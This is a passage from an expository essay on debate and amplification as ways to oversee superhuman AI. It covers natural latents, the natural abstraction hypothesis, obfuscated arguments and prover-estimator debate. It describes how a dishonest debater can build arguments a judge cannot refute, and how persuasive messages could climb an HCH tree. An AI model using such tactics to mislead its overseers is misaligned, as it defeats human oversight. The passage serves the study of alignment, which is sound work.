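2. *Mediation*: each latent variable fully explains the connection between the two parts. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ in the human's model, and independent given Λ′ in the machine's.

Their theorem is that Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Λ′, whatever Λ′ the machine uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. If Λ is a function of Λ′, anyone who knows the value of Λ′ can in principle work out the value of Λ.

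The proof is short in the exact case. If Λ is a natural latent, you can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match. Given any value of Λ′, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Results that always match can be independent only if they never vary, so each value of Λ′ allows only one value of Λ.

No weaker condition would be enough, because the machine could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, or X₂, and both satisfy the mediation condition. If Λ has to be a function of whatever latent variable the machine uses, it must meet the redundancy condition, which requires that Λ can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

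Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the result. In Carol's example, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won a batch.

The theorem offers some hope for the diamond in the vault. Suppose the supervisors have a camera picture and a reading from a scale under the diamond. If the diamond's presence is a natural latent between the two, any machine that fully explains how they are connected has the information about whether the diamond is there, even if no part of the machine stands for a diamond. But the diamond's presence is a natural latent only if each source reveals it, and the picture doesn't reveal it when a thief has tampered with the camera. If such thefts are rare, the conditions still hold approximately, so the translation can fail in exactly those cases without contradicting the theorem.

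The theorem also applies with the roles reversed. If the machine's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of any human concept that explains the same observations. But the machine may also use concepts that are not natural latents. For example, it might keep the full list of 500 flips while the human keeps only the bias. The machine could then report the bias to the human, but nothing in the human's concept would correspond to the 317th flip.

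Even when a translation exists, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would have to work hard to figure out which words refer to which natural latents. In Christiano's example of a room simulated atom by atom, whether someone is angry may be a function of the atoms, but the humans in the tree still have to search for that function.

### When the machine predicts better

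People want to supervise a superhuman model because it can predict things they can't, so the human and the machine will often give different probabilities to the same observations. The theorem doesn't apply to those observations.

Wentworth and Lorell require people and the machine to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. A machine that forecasts next month's weather far better than people do may still agree with them about what two thermometers in the same room will show. If so, it must have the information that people call the room's temperature.

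The theorem assumes exact agreement, but the argument extends to small disagreements if their size, in bits, is added to the error. Large disagreements make the result useless. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 90 per cent to an event and the human assigns 10 per cent. This disagreement alone adds 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9), or about 2.5 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question never carries more than one bit of uncertainty, so a guarantee with an error of up to 2.5 bits cannot show whether the machine's concepts determine the answer.

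A person could remove the disagreement by adopting the machine's forecasts. But the theorem also requires the person to have a latent variable that explains how the observations are connected, and the forecasts don't supply one. Formally, the person could use half of the raw data as the latent variable. The theorem would then show only that someone could calculate the machine's natural latents from the raw data, which wouldn't help a judge.

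Wentworth and Lorell's example from science is more encouraging. If an old theory predicted some part of the world correctly, its natural latents for that part will carry over into any new theory that fully explains the same observations. They suggest this could help explain why general relativity has to agree with Newton's theory under ordinary conditions. A superhuman model would therefore still have the information behind our concepts wherever those concepts already work well.

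This may be enough for a debater to state a conclusion in our terms, such as that a bridge will collapse. The debater's reasons are harder to state in our terms, because they may depend on latent variables that explain patterns people never predicted. Learning that water is H₂O changed what chemists predicted, but they kept the concept of water, so people can share a concept even when their predictions differ greatly. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover such cases. Even if it did, someone with only the older concept of water would need to learn some chemistry to follow an argument about hydrogen.

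### Why Wentworth rejects task decomposition

Wentworth dislikes amplification and debate, even though he expects humans and machines to share concepts. In 2022 he wrote an attack on both, which he described as one-sided and meant to convey his intuitions rather than his considered view. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and compared debate to an extremely long jury trial.

He argues mostly from ordinary working life. He thinks anyone who has done intellectual work at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that humans are bad at dividing it up. Most people in real bureaucracies honestly try to help, so he doesn't expect good intentions to make an imaginary one work. He gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the business wants and the lawyer knows the law, but he would expect a better contract from an owner who was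 also an expert in the law. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve the problem of dividing intellectual work, and he thinks they still have no good general solution. He also thought Ought's relay experiments, in which people took short turns at one programming problem, confirmed what he expected.

A commenter who had worked on engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding of the task largely overlaps. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm. If 100 people each spent a tenth as long on the project, nobody would understand it well enough to notice such a solution, and the commenter thought the project would collapse.

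This is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. You can hand a subproblem to someone else if a short summary contains everything the rest of the team needs to know about it. If the world determines which summaries work, it also determines which ways of splitting the problem work, and someone with fifteen minutes may not find a good one. Everyone on the engineering team can have the concept of a laser without knowing that they need to choose the laser and the algorithm together.

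Wentworth agrees that some problems split well. Production lines and competitive markets both depend on good splits. But if people relied on decomposition as their main way to make AI safe, they would have to split every subproblem, then every subproblem of those. One subproblem that humans can't split without missing something crucial could block the whole plan. Suppose there are 300 subproblems, and people have a 99 per cent chance of splitting each one well. If the failures are independent, the chance of splitting all of them well is only about 5 per cent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people could sometimes notice a bad split and try another, or give the difficult subproblem to one person for a month.

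He was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. One likely reason is that mathematicians can use a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) without knowing its proof. The lemma's statement contains everything they need, which is rarely true of a legal clause or a laser specification.

Several commenters thought the comparison with human organisations was unfair. One said that economists attribute most organisational inefficiency to people's differing interests, so copies of one person, who would share the same goals, should avoid most of it. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought a large part of the difficulty was working out whose contribution had helped. Another commenter agreed, describing a shared house during the pandemic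 where the housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed to charge for each unit of infection risk.

A commenter also objected that AI copies could prepare far better than people. Designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas the cost of training human employees grows with their number. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, proposals should make it central and researchers should test it on humans now. The same commenter argued that size would help too, since 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

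He also thought that someone deep in a large tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message were persuasive enough, each person would pass it upwards, whether or not it was true. In a very large tree, there would be many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those people were most easily persuaded to pass on.

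Wentworth was less pessimistic about copies of people who could organise themselves as they liked. He thought a society of copies of himself would do fine, with small teams working in person, forums for teams to communicate, and bounties for solving problems. He would be even more confident if they could run experiments. His objection, like Yudkowsky's criticism of amplification, is therefore strongest against a tree of people who each do one small task.

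This evidence bears less directly on debate, where the judge doesn't have to split up the task. But some of the difficulty with the contract remains. If the owner judges a debate between two lawyers, the best contract may depend on a fact about the business that neither lawyer knows and the owner doesn't realise is relevant.

### Minds with different senses, limits and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, another forum post, rejects the claim that different minds converge. It argues that when two minds use the same abstractions, this is almost entirely because the minds are similar, and not because of anything about the world. It describes four differences that would lead them to form different ones:

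- *Senses*: a system with a colour camera may form a concept of blue, while a system that sees the same scenes in black and white won't.
- *Surroundings*: someone on North Sentinel Island, whose people live in isolation, probably has no concept of a laptop.
- *Limits on memory*: two programs play a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. They score points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each square and colour, 72 in all. A program that has to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and need only four rules.
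- *Goals*: if a program instead scores points for a white rim and a black centre, it will learn "rim" and "centre", and has no use for "top half".

Restricting the hypothesis to minds alike in all four respects could save it, but the post points out that this comes close to saying that identical minds have identical concepts.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that only the surroundings need to match. Minds with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. Minds with different limits and goals should also converge, as long as those limits and goals push them towards general-purpose abilities and they acquire them. The defender accepted that a failure to converge in such cases would falsify the hypothesis. The programs in the grid game don't count, because they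 can do only one thing.

On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker minds use some of the set, and fully general ones need nearly all of it. A mind can avoid them by simulating every particle, which takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using a bad abstraction, which leads to wrong predictions. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use the natural ones. This explains why Wentworth made an exception for huge hardware, since a machine with enough computing power has less need to reason efficiently.

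In another reply, both programs play on the same board. The program concerned with the top half then has to learn "rim" and "centre" as well to predict its opponent's moves. Similarly, a debater has a strong reason to learn the judge's concepts because it has to predict the judge, but the judge doesn't have the same opportunity to learn the debater's.

Research on image recognition provides a harder case for debate. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes experiments in which researchers altered training images so that the only useful features left were patterns that mean nothing to people. Networks trained on these images still did well on ordinary test images, and the patterns also worked for networks with different designs, so the networks had in effect converged on features that humans don't use. The post attributes this to the limits of the training images and expects systems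 with richer input, such as video, to form more human concepts. That seems plausible for shapes and objects. It is less reassuring for subjects people have little direct experience of, such as quantum mechanics, where the post itself expects AI systems to form abstractions that people can't interpret unaided.

Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis very directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, proposed a way to refute one version of it. Under this version, every type of structure that is natural for describing how fluids flow should match some type of meaning that human language can express, such as that of a noun, a verb or a short phrase. A type of structure that matched none of them would refute it. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, criticized the lack of major experimental tests almost two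 years after he announced a project to run them. Wentworth replied that he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but not necessarily in a form that other people could assess.

Yudkowsky expects AIs to share human concepts on some subjects but not others. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* quotes him as saying that AI thoughts are probably "incredibly alien", but that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the AI's own workings. An AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", for instance, because easiness isn't part of the environment and the AI may have nothing like human effort. If he is right, a judge could follow a debate about chemistry more easily than one about why the model prefers a particular plan.

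## Whether shared concepts would prevent obfuscated arguments

If experts and laypeople had the same concepts, obfuscated arguments might be less of a problem. An appendix to the 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano says when a gap between their concepts does damage. A model must have rich concepts or instincts that let it answer the original question quickly. Someone must also be able to build an obfuscated argument whose structure is so different that these concepts don't help the model find the flaw. Then one of two things has to go wrong:

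- Every argument a human could follow is so long and unwieldy that the model might not find an error in it.
- The model would find any error in such an argument, but it can't convince the judge of this.

Suppose an experienced engineer sees from the drawings for a footbridge that the beams are far too thin for the span. A colleague defends the design with a 400-line calculation that contains one wrong figure. She can tell from the proportions that the conclusion is wrong, but not which line is. Her own case, written out for a lay judge, also takes 400 lines. Her colleague's failure to find a mistake in it is good evidence that she is right if any competent engineer would spot one in minutes, but weak evidence if engineers often miss mistakes in calculations like hers. But the judge doesn't know that engineers can spot mistakes this quickly, and the engineer knows it only from the hundreds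 of calculations she has checked.

A reply under the 2020 post points out that the colleague's calculation only has to look innocent to the judge. The expert can find it suspicious, as long as she can't explain why.

If the judge could also see that the beams were too thin, the engineer could make her case in one line. She could win without finding the wrong figure, which would be as hard to find as before. Shared concepts may therefore help the honest side even when they don't help find the false step.

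### Barnes's two classes of hope

Barnes returned to the problem in June 2025, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which announced new debate rules designed to handle it. She divided the hopes people might have about obfuscated arguments into two classes.

One possibility is that obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice. Barnes finds it plausible that her recipe for building them doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She doesn't say which assumptions, but the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests a candidate. At every level, the recipe needs a new subclaim that neither debater can settle. If only a few quantities matter in a subject, such as weight and displaced volume for a melting iceberg, two debaters who understand it can settle most claims about them. The dishonest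 debater would have to argue about details such as the pressure on each face of the ice, which a judge might find odd. This is speculative, and the early evidence is against it, because the iceberg puzzle is one of those for which Barnes and Christiano built an obfuscated argument.

The problem would also be rare if most of what debaters know had an honest argument that was compact and stable, meaning that small errors wouldn't overturn it. Barnes thinks counterexamples, such as translation, are easy to find but may be relatively rare. She also suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments used the wrong tactics. They might have made more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. In the debate about the two pipes, for example, the point about perpetual motion did not depend on either side's claims about pressure.

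The other class of hope is that researchers can find rules to distinguish debates that follow the structure of the debaters' own understanding, where they could easily say which branch contained a flaw if there was one, from debates where they have no idea. According to Barnes, this is the difference, besides length, between the proof of a primality test and the argument that a number has no factors. The debaters have high-level mathematical concepts that let them quickly decide whether a proposed lemma is correct, but none that tells them which range of numbers contains a factor.

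Such rules would let judges trust some arguments that are long and fragile when written out for a human, if the debaters have a faster way to find a faulty branch. Barnes notes that the rules would not help when a model knows something but has no argument for it that humans can understand.

The mathematical concepts in her example protect the proof because the debaters have them, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would help debate mainly by giving concepts to the judge.

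### Four cases

A judge can share the debaters' concepts whether or not the debaters can find a flaw, and there are examples of every combination.

| | The debaters can find a flaw | The debaters can't find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge has the concepts** | An ordinary dispute about a code change | An argument that a large number has no factors |
| **The judge lacks the concepts** | A machine-checked proof whose idea nobody grasps | A translation by a model that learned the language only from text in that language |

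Sorting the examples this way is a matter of interpretation, especially for translation. But the factoring example is enough to show that shared concepts do not always prevent obfuscated arguments. The judge and both debaters understand every concept in the argument and can check by computer whether one number divides another, yet none of them knows which range contains the factor. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, capable minds share many concepts, but sharing concepts would not give them a fact that none of them knows. If someone discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, it would help because the debaters had learned something new, whether or not the judge understood the method.

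Factoring may be a special case, since cryptographers chose it for its difficulty, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that it would defeat a real debate. The debate about the two pipes is less artificial. Barnes played both sides, so both debaters had essentially the same concepts, but she still couldn't find the false step in an argument she had written herself.

Formal proofs show that shared concepts are not always necessary either. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would catch a false step even in a million-line proof that depends on an idea no mathematician understands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates might require Lean proofs for all mathematical subclaims and leave the fuzzier ones to debate.

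People still need some of the concepts, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. If a model proves in Lean that a bridge is "safe", an engineer has to read the definition of "safe", though not the proof. For most questions about policy or people, nobody has a formal statement that others would trust.

The translation case is like the dispute over "reluctantly". In Christiano's version in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, one debater says the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success", and the other says it means "minor success". Neither can settle this for the judge, because the evidence is spread thinly over many phrases.

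Translation may not belong in the bottom row of the table. The judge knows what a great success is, and lacks only the language that all the evidence is written in. If that doesn't count as lacking a concept, translation belongs next to factoring, as another case where shared concepts don't help.

A commenter suggested that each debater could write a whole dictionary, and the judge could decide which was more helpful for understanding a random Klingon passage. The reply was that running such a debate many times would probably take too many resources. A dictionary also leaves out most of what people know about a language, so a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator.

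Shared concepts might still make obfuscated arguments rarer, or easier for a judge to reject, in at least three ways. Barnes, Christiano, Brown-Cohen and Irving have each made points that support parts of this account, but the link to the natural abstraction hypothesis is conjecture.

### Shorter honest arguments

If the judge understands the expert's terms, the honest debater can stop explaining sooner, which could greatly improve the honest side's chances. With 50 independent leaf claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, an argument had a 61 per cent chance of being sound. If the judge could settle claims higher up the tree, so that only five were needed, the chance would be 95 per cent.

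The dishonest debater could still make her argument as long as she liked, but if honest arguments were usually short, the judge could refuse long ones. In her exchange with Brown-Cohen, Irving and others, Barnes said she had never claimed that judges would have to be fooled, since they can ignore any argument that might be obfuscated. However, they would then also reject true conclusions whose only honest arguments look like obfuscated ones. If more true conclusions had short arguments, strict judges would reject fewer of them.

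However, a judge can have a concept without being able to judge claims that use it. Everyone in the factoring debate understands the claim "there is no factor in this range". The same difficulty arose in everyday physics, in one of Barnes and Christiano's honest argument trees, for a puzzle called "Three bergs". The tree had more than 20 claims, although only one branch had reached a leaf. According to a note on the tree, its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages the debater could quote, so the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular claim. The debater would have to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy of water and air. A judge may well have heard of all these forces and still not know how they add up.

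A judge who learns the expert's vocabulary still lacks the expert's experience with it, and may accept a false claim because it sounds like something an expert would say.

Sharing a system of concepts can even make errors harder to notice. A reader of the 2020 post argued that wrong beliefs come in sets, in which some beliefs explain away the contradictions that others cause. In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance they thought all fuels contained. They could follow each other's arguments easily, and a debate among them might have been short and clear but still reached the wrong conclusion.

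### Knowing what a debater should be able to check

The rules Barnes hopes for need a way to tell whether a debater would have found a flaw if there was one. A judge who shared the debaters' concepts might be able to tell, as a mathematician could in the factoring debate. If people and models divide up other subjects in the same way, judges might learn what to expect there.

A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether there is a reason this is difficult. The hope is to show that obfuscation is possible only in certain circumstances that we can identify. The judge might then only need to recognise those circumstances, which could be easier than understanding the whole subject.

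But a sense of what is hard to check, like the engineer's, may be impossible to pass on, and even experts who share the same concepts sometimes misjudge it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Before then, they would have told a judge that any flaw would already have been found.

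The natural abstraction hypothesis also implies little about this kind of knowledge. It is about summaries of the world, whereas how hard a claim is to check depends on who checks it. This is why Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would share our concept of "easy to understand". A model might immediately spot an error that would take a mathematician a month to find, and miss one that a student would catch. A judge whose sense of difficulty comes from human work could therefore overestimate or underestimate how hard an error is for the model to find.

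The judge also has to know that the debaters are evenly matched. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, he would expect that she could steer through arguments in ways Bob couldn't defend against. Bob's failure to find a flaw would then be weak evidence that there was none, however well the judge understood the subject.

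### Separate lines of evidence

If the parts of the world affect each other only in ways that a short summary can capture, debaters could divide an argument where those parts meet. For example, one subclaim might be about the load on a beam and another about the strength of the steel, with a single number connecting them.

Narrow interfaces are not enough. The factoring argument already has the narrowest possible ones, since each range contributes a single yes or no to the conclusion, but it still fails if one answer in a thousand is wrong. An argument is safer if several parts support the same conclusion independently, so that it can still hold when one of them is false.

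Brown-Cohen and Irving say that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that humans judge directly. The construction takes majority votes over this evidence, an approach that goes back to John von Neumann. Suppose a debater has 11 pieces of evidence, each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

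Natural latents look like a promising source of such evidence, because they can be recovered from many separate places. If a debate depends on the temperature of a room, the honest debater can cite many thermometers, and one bad reading won't change the result. But this is only a resemblance between two theories with different definitions, and showing that claims about natural latents have stable arguments would take a proof.

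The independence of the evidence is also hard to check. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, describes the case where all the pieces rely on the same flawed source. Its author says that no specialist has checked it, but the basic calculation is standard statistics. If the source fails 10 per cent of the time, each piece is wrong at the same rate, so a judge who checks them one at a time will notice nothing unusual. But the pieces all fail together, so the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, no matter how many pieces there are. Even if the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, averaging a million pieces of evidence reduces the error no more than averaging about 100 independent ones.

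Debate may be especially exposed to this problem, because one model usually supplies all the evidence for its side. A human judge might recognise every concept in three pieces of evidence and still not know that they share a source. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether judges can tell when three pieces of evidence are independent, and leave the question open. They also made their claim about independent evidence before the July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which corrects an error in the definition of stability. The main theorem in that version assumes that the honest debater has a stable argument.

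The debater must also be able to answer the questions that supply the evidence. Otherwise, Irving points out, one could manufacture plenty of independent evidence by turning a problem into arithmetic and evaluating it at many different numbers, much as the proof of IP = PSPACE does. He therefore requires *provability by the debater*, meaning that the debater itself knows the right answer to every subclaim in its argument.

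Some questions may have no separate lines of evidence. Barnes notes that the stability requirement seems to exclude arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Contracts have the same weakness, since ten good clauses don't make up for a bad one, even if the parties understand them all.

Jacob Pfau, one of Irving's co-authors, has suggested a way to test how often debaters can find stable arguments. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they argue about whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is correct but uses unusual techniques, so showing that a proof works doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. Yet a judge who was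 a mathematician would know all the concepts involved.

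## Whether a debate can be judged without finding the false step

In the debates described so far, an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument has to dispute a step, and he nearly always picks a true one. *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025, lets him state his uncertainty instead. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each of the prover's claims is true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which she can't do if neither debater knows where the false step is.

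### How the rounds work

Call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob. In the corrected version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol makes a random draw with that probability and pays Alice a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
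2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob says how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is. With three subclaims, there are eight combinations.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it would make the answer yes. This tests whether Bob's new figures fit his old one.
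5. Alice picks one subclaim. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the question, starting from the probability Bob has just given it.
6. When a subclaim is small enough, a human judges it directly, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob gave a probability of 40 per cent and Alice says it was too low. She gains 0.6 if the draw comes out yes and loses 0.4 if it comes out no. On average, she gains nothing if Bob's new figures also imply 40 per cent, and she comes out ahead only if they imply more. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Each test counts for more than the one before by a fixed factor, and the human verdict counts most.

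In older forms of debate, the critic chose which claim to pursue, but here Alice does. She therefore has to find the error, and she has to find it in Bob's numbers.

### Why a bluff earns nothing

The false argument that a number has no factors, with three ranges at each split, is an example. Bob can run a primality test, so he gives the claim "this number is prime" a probability of 0. Alice says this is too low and claims that none of the three ranges contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which range contains the smaller prime factor, so he says that exactly one of her three claims is false, with each equally likely. Every combination he allows contains a false claim, so every draw gives "not prime", which agrees with his 0, and Alice gains nothing.

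Alice then picks a range. Bob has given her claim about it a probability of 2/3, and she can't tell whether this is too low or too high unless she knows something about where the factor is. After five splits they reach one of 243 small ranges, and Bob's probability that it contains no factor is 242/243. The judge checks the range. If Alice said Bob's figure was too low, she gains 1/243 in 242 cases out of 243 and loses 242/243 in the other, so on average she again gains nothing.

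Bob's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. To prove that Bob can produce such probabilities, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that assigns every combination the same probability. If Alice has some way to tell its probabilities from the true answers, they adjust the probabilities so that it no longer works, then look for another. They show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. The resulting Bob is not enormously larger than Alice and uses her abilities at every step.

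Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each shift requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether this was why she doubted that the result mattered much in practice. For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

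### What the honest prover needs

Bob can be dishonest too. Suppose the true answer is yes and Alice says so, but Bob gives that answer a probability of only 40 per cent. To avoid contradicting himself, he must also misstate the probabilities of her subclaims, by an amount that depends on how they support the answer.

Suppose the answer is yes exactly when three subclaims are all true, and all three are. Bob can give each subclaim an 80 per cent chance of being true and say that at most one is false. The chance that one of them is false is then 60 per cent, which is the figure he needs. His error of 60 percentage points about the answer becomes an error of only 20 points about each subclaim. If he does the same at every level, the error falls to a quarter of a point after five levels, and Alice gains very little by exposing it.

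If any two of the three subclaims are enough, Bob has to make two of them false at once. To reach 60 per cent, he has to be wrong by 40 points about at least one subclaim. After five levels, he is still wrong by about 8 points.

*Stability* measures this difference. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim comes out wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most ρε. ρ is 3 when all three true subclaims are required, and 1.5 when two are enough. Mathematicians call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* studies it under that name.

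The main theorem in the first version contained an error because of how it defined stability. The definition used the probability of one subclaim given the truth of others, whereas the corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two can differ greatly. In the factoring argument, the claim about the third range has an overall probability of 2/3, but it is certainly false if the first two ranges contain no factor. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

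In the corrected protocol, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round because Bob can shrink his error by at most that factor. He therefore gains nothing by spreading a lie thinly and waiting. In the example where two subclaims are enough, Alice loses about 0.05 of her first reward because of Bob's opening lie, and he later loses at least 0.08. In general, he loses at least ρ times what he saved.

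Alice can collect this only if she knows in which direction Bob is wrong. This is why the theorem requires provability by the debater, meaning that she must know the right answer to every subclaim.

### The theorem and its price

Theorem 6.1 of the corrected paper states what each side can secure. Let V be Alice's total reward, d the number of levels, q the number of subclaims in each split, and n the length of the question.

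- *Completeness*: Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim on all but a fraction γ of questions, and her argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then she has a strategy for which 𝔼[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: For every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward over all questions to at most P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. His size is at most proportional to q·2³q·n·d²/η², where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q.

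The soundness half doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable or Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims. Together, the two halves tie her reward to how often she is right. If she always has a stable argument and tells the truth, she gets at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she is right half the time, she gets at most about half as much, and if she is always wrong, she gets almost nothing. A developer could therefore tell from her average reward whether training had worked. These bounds hold only on average, so the judge can still reward a wrong answer to a particular question.

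The guarantee depends heavily on ρ. The table gives the results for an argument with three subclaims at each split and five levels.

| What the conclusion needs at each level | ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed average reward | Debates before a useful training signal, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims, all true | 3 | 1/729 | 243 |
| Any two, and all three are true | 1.5 | about 1/11 | 8 |
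| Any two, and only two are true | 2 | 1/64 | 32 |

The exponent is 6 rather than 5 because the opening reward is one step smaller than the first test. These rewards are averages rather than chances of winning, on a scale where the final human verdict is worth at most 1.

The last column uses the estimate that training needs about ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. If all three subclaims are needed, this is 243 debates, which is also the number of leaf claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ordinary recursive debate needs the same number when the critic picks subclaims at random, so prover-estimator debate doesn't reduce the number of debates in this case.

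Bob also has to be larger, because the error η has to be well below Alice's guaranteed reward, or it will hide the difference between an honest and a dishonest prover. His size grows with 1/η², so halving the guaranteed reward makes him four times as large. The guaranteed reward is 64 times smaller when all three subclaims are needed than when all three are true and any two are enough, so the bound on Bob's size is 4,096 times larger.

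The guarantee gets much weaker as the debate gets deeper. At 20 levels, it is about 1 in 5,000 if a claim needs only two of its three subclaims to be true, and about 1 in 10 billion if it needs all three.

A vote among pieces of evidence doesn't always give a low ρ. In the paper's example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion fails if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, which is worse than for a conclusion that needs all three of its subclaims.

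Adding evidence also raises the bound on Bob's size, because he has to give a probability for every combination of subclaims. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than eight billion for eleven. Alice could group her evidence into smaller votes, but that adds levels.

Barnes's remark that stability excludes arguments in which errors accumulate was about the first version. Under the corrected theorem, a split into q subclaims never has a ρ above q, so such arguments are allowed but take as much work as checking everything. In practice, this nearly rules out long arguments of this kind.

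### Where the assumption about concepts returns

Prover-estimator debate needs only a weaker form of the findability claim, because Bob no longer has to locate the false step. It still needs the existence claim, because the theorem covers only questions where the true answer, whichever it is, has a proof that could be checked step by step with human judgement, in time polynomial in the question's length. Every argument must eventually reach a claim that a human can judge.

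Provability also requires the prover to know the answer at every level, from the question down to these leaves. It can be hard to find leaves that the prover knows and the judge can check, as the translator who renders an adverb as "reluctantly" shows. If she offers claims about meaning, such as that the speaker in a certain sentence is hesitating, she knows the answers, but a judge who can't read the language can't settle them. If she offers claims about counts, such as how often the adverb appears near the word for "fear", the judge can check them with a search, but she doesn't know the answers because she learned the word's meaning without keeping the counts.

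UK AISI raises the same concern about research taste in its sketch of a safety case, since research taste may be hard to defend by deduction. Even where a deductive argument exists, its tree may be very large, and a deep tree weakens the prover's guarantee.

When the conditions fail, the translator has no guaranteed reward for a correct translation, but she doesn't get a false one past the judge, at least on average. If the model's concepts are far from the judge's, the loss is that debate can't help with some questions.

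The theorem also assumes that Bob can use Alice's abilities at every step of his own computation, which is why Irving wants the debaters to be evenly matched. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, he called the condition "B knows what A knows". He thinks similar models would meet it if Bob can see either Alice's thoughts or everything she was given to read.

### Usefulness and safety

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in the 2020 post. Judges could already avoid being fooled by ignoring suspect arguments, and the unsolved problem was telling a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates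 the problem.

Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects it, and a dishonest prover still earns almost nothing. They accept that their paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments, and Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

Both seem right, because they concern different halves of the theorem. Barnes wanted a way to accept the proof behind a primality test while rejecting the argument that a number has no factors. Both of these arguments need every step to be true, so in both ρ is as large as the number of subclaims in each split. An honest prover who knows every step of the proof earns more than a bluffer, but for a long proof the difference is too small to train on.

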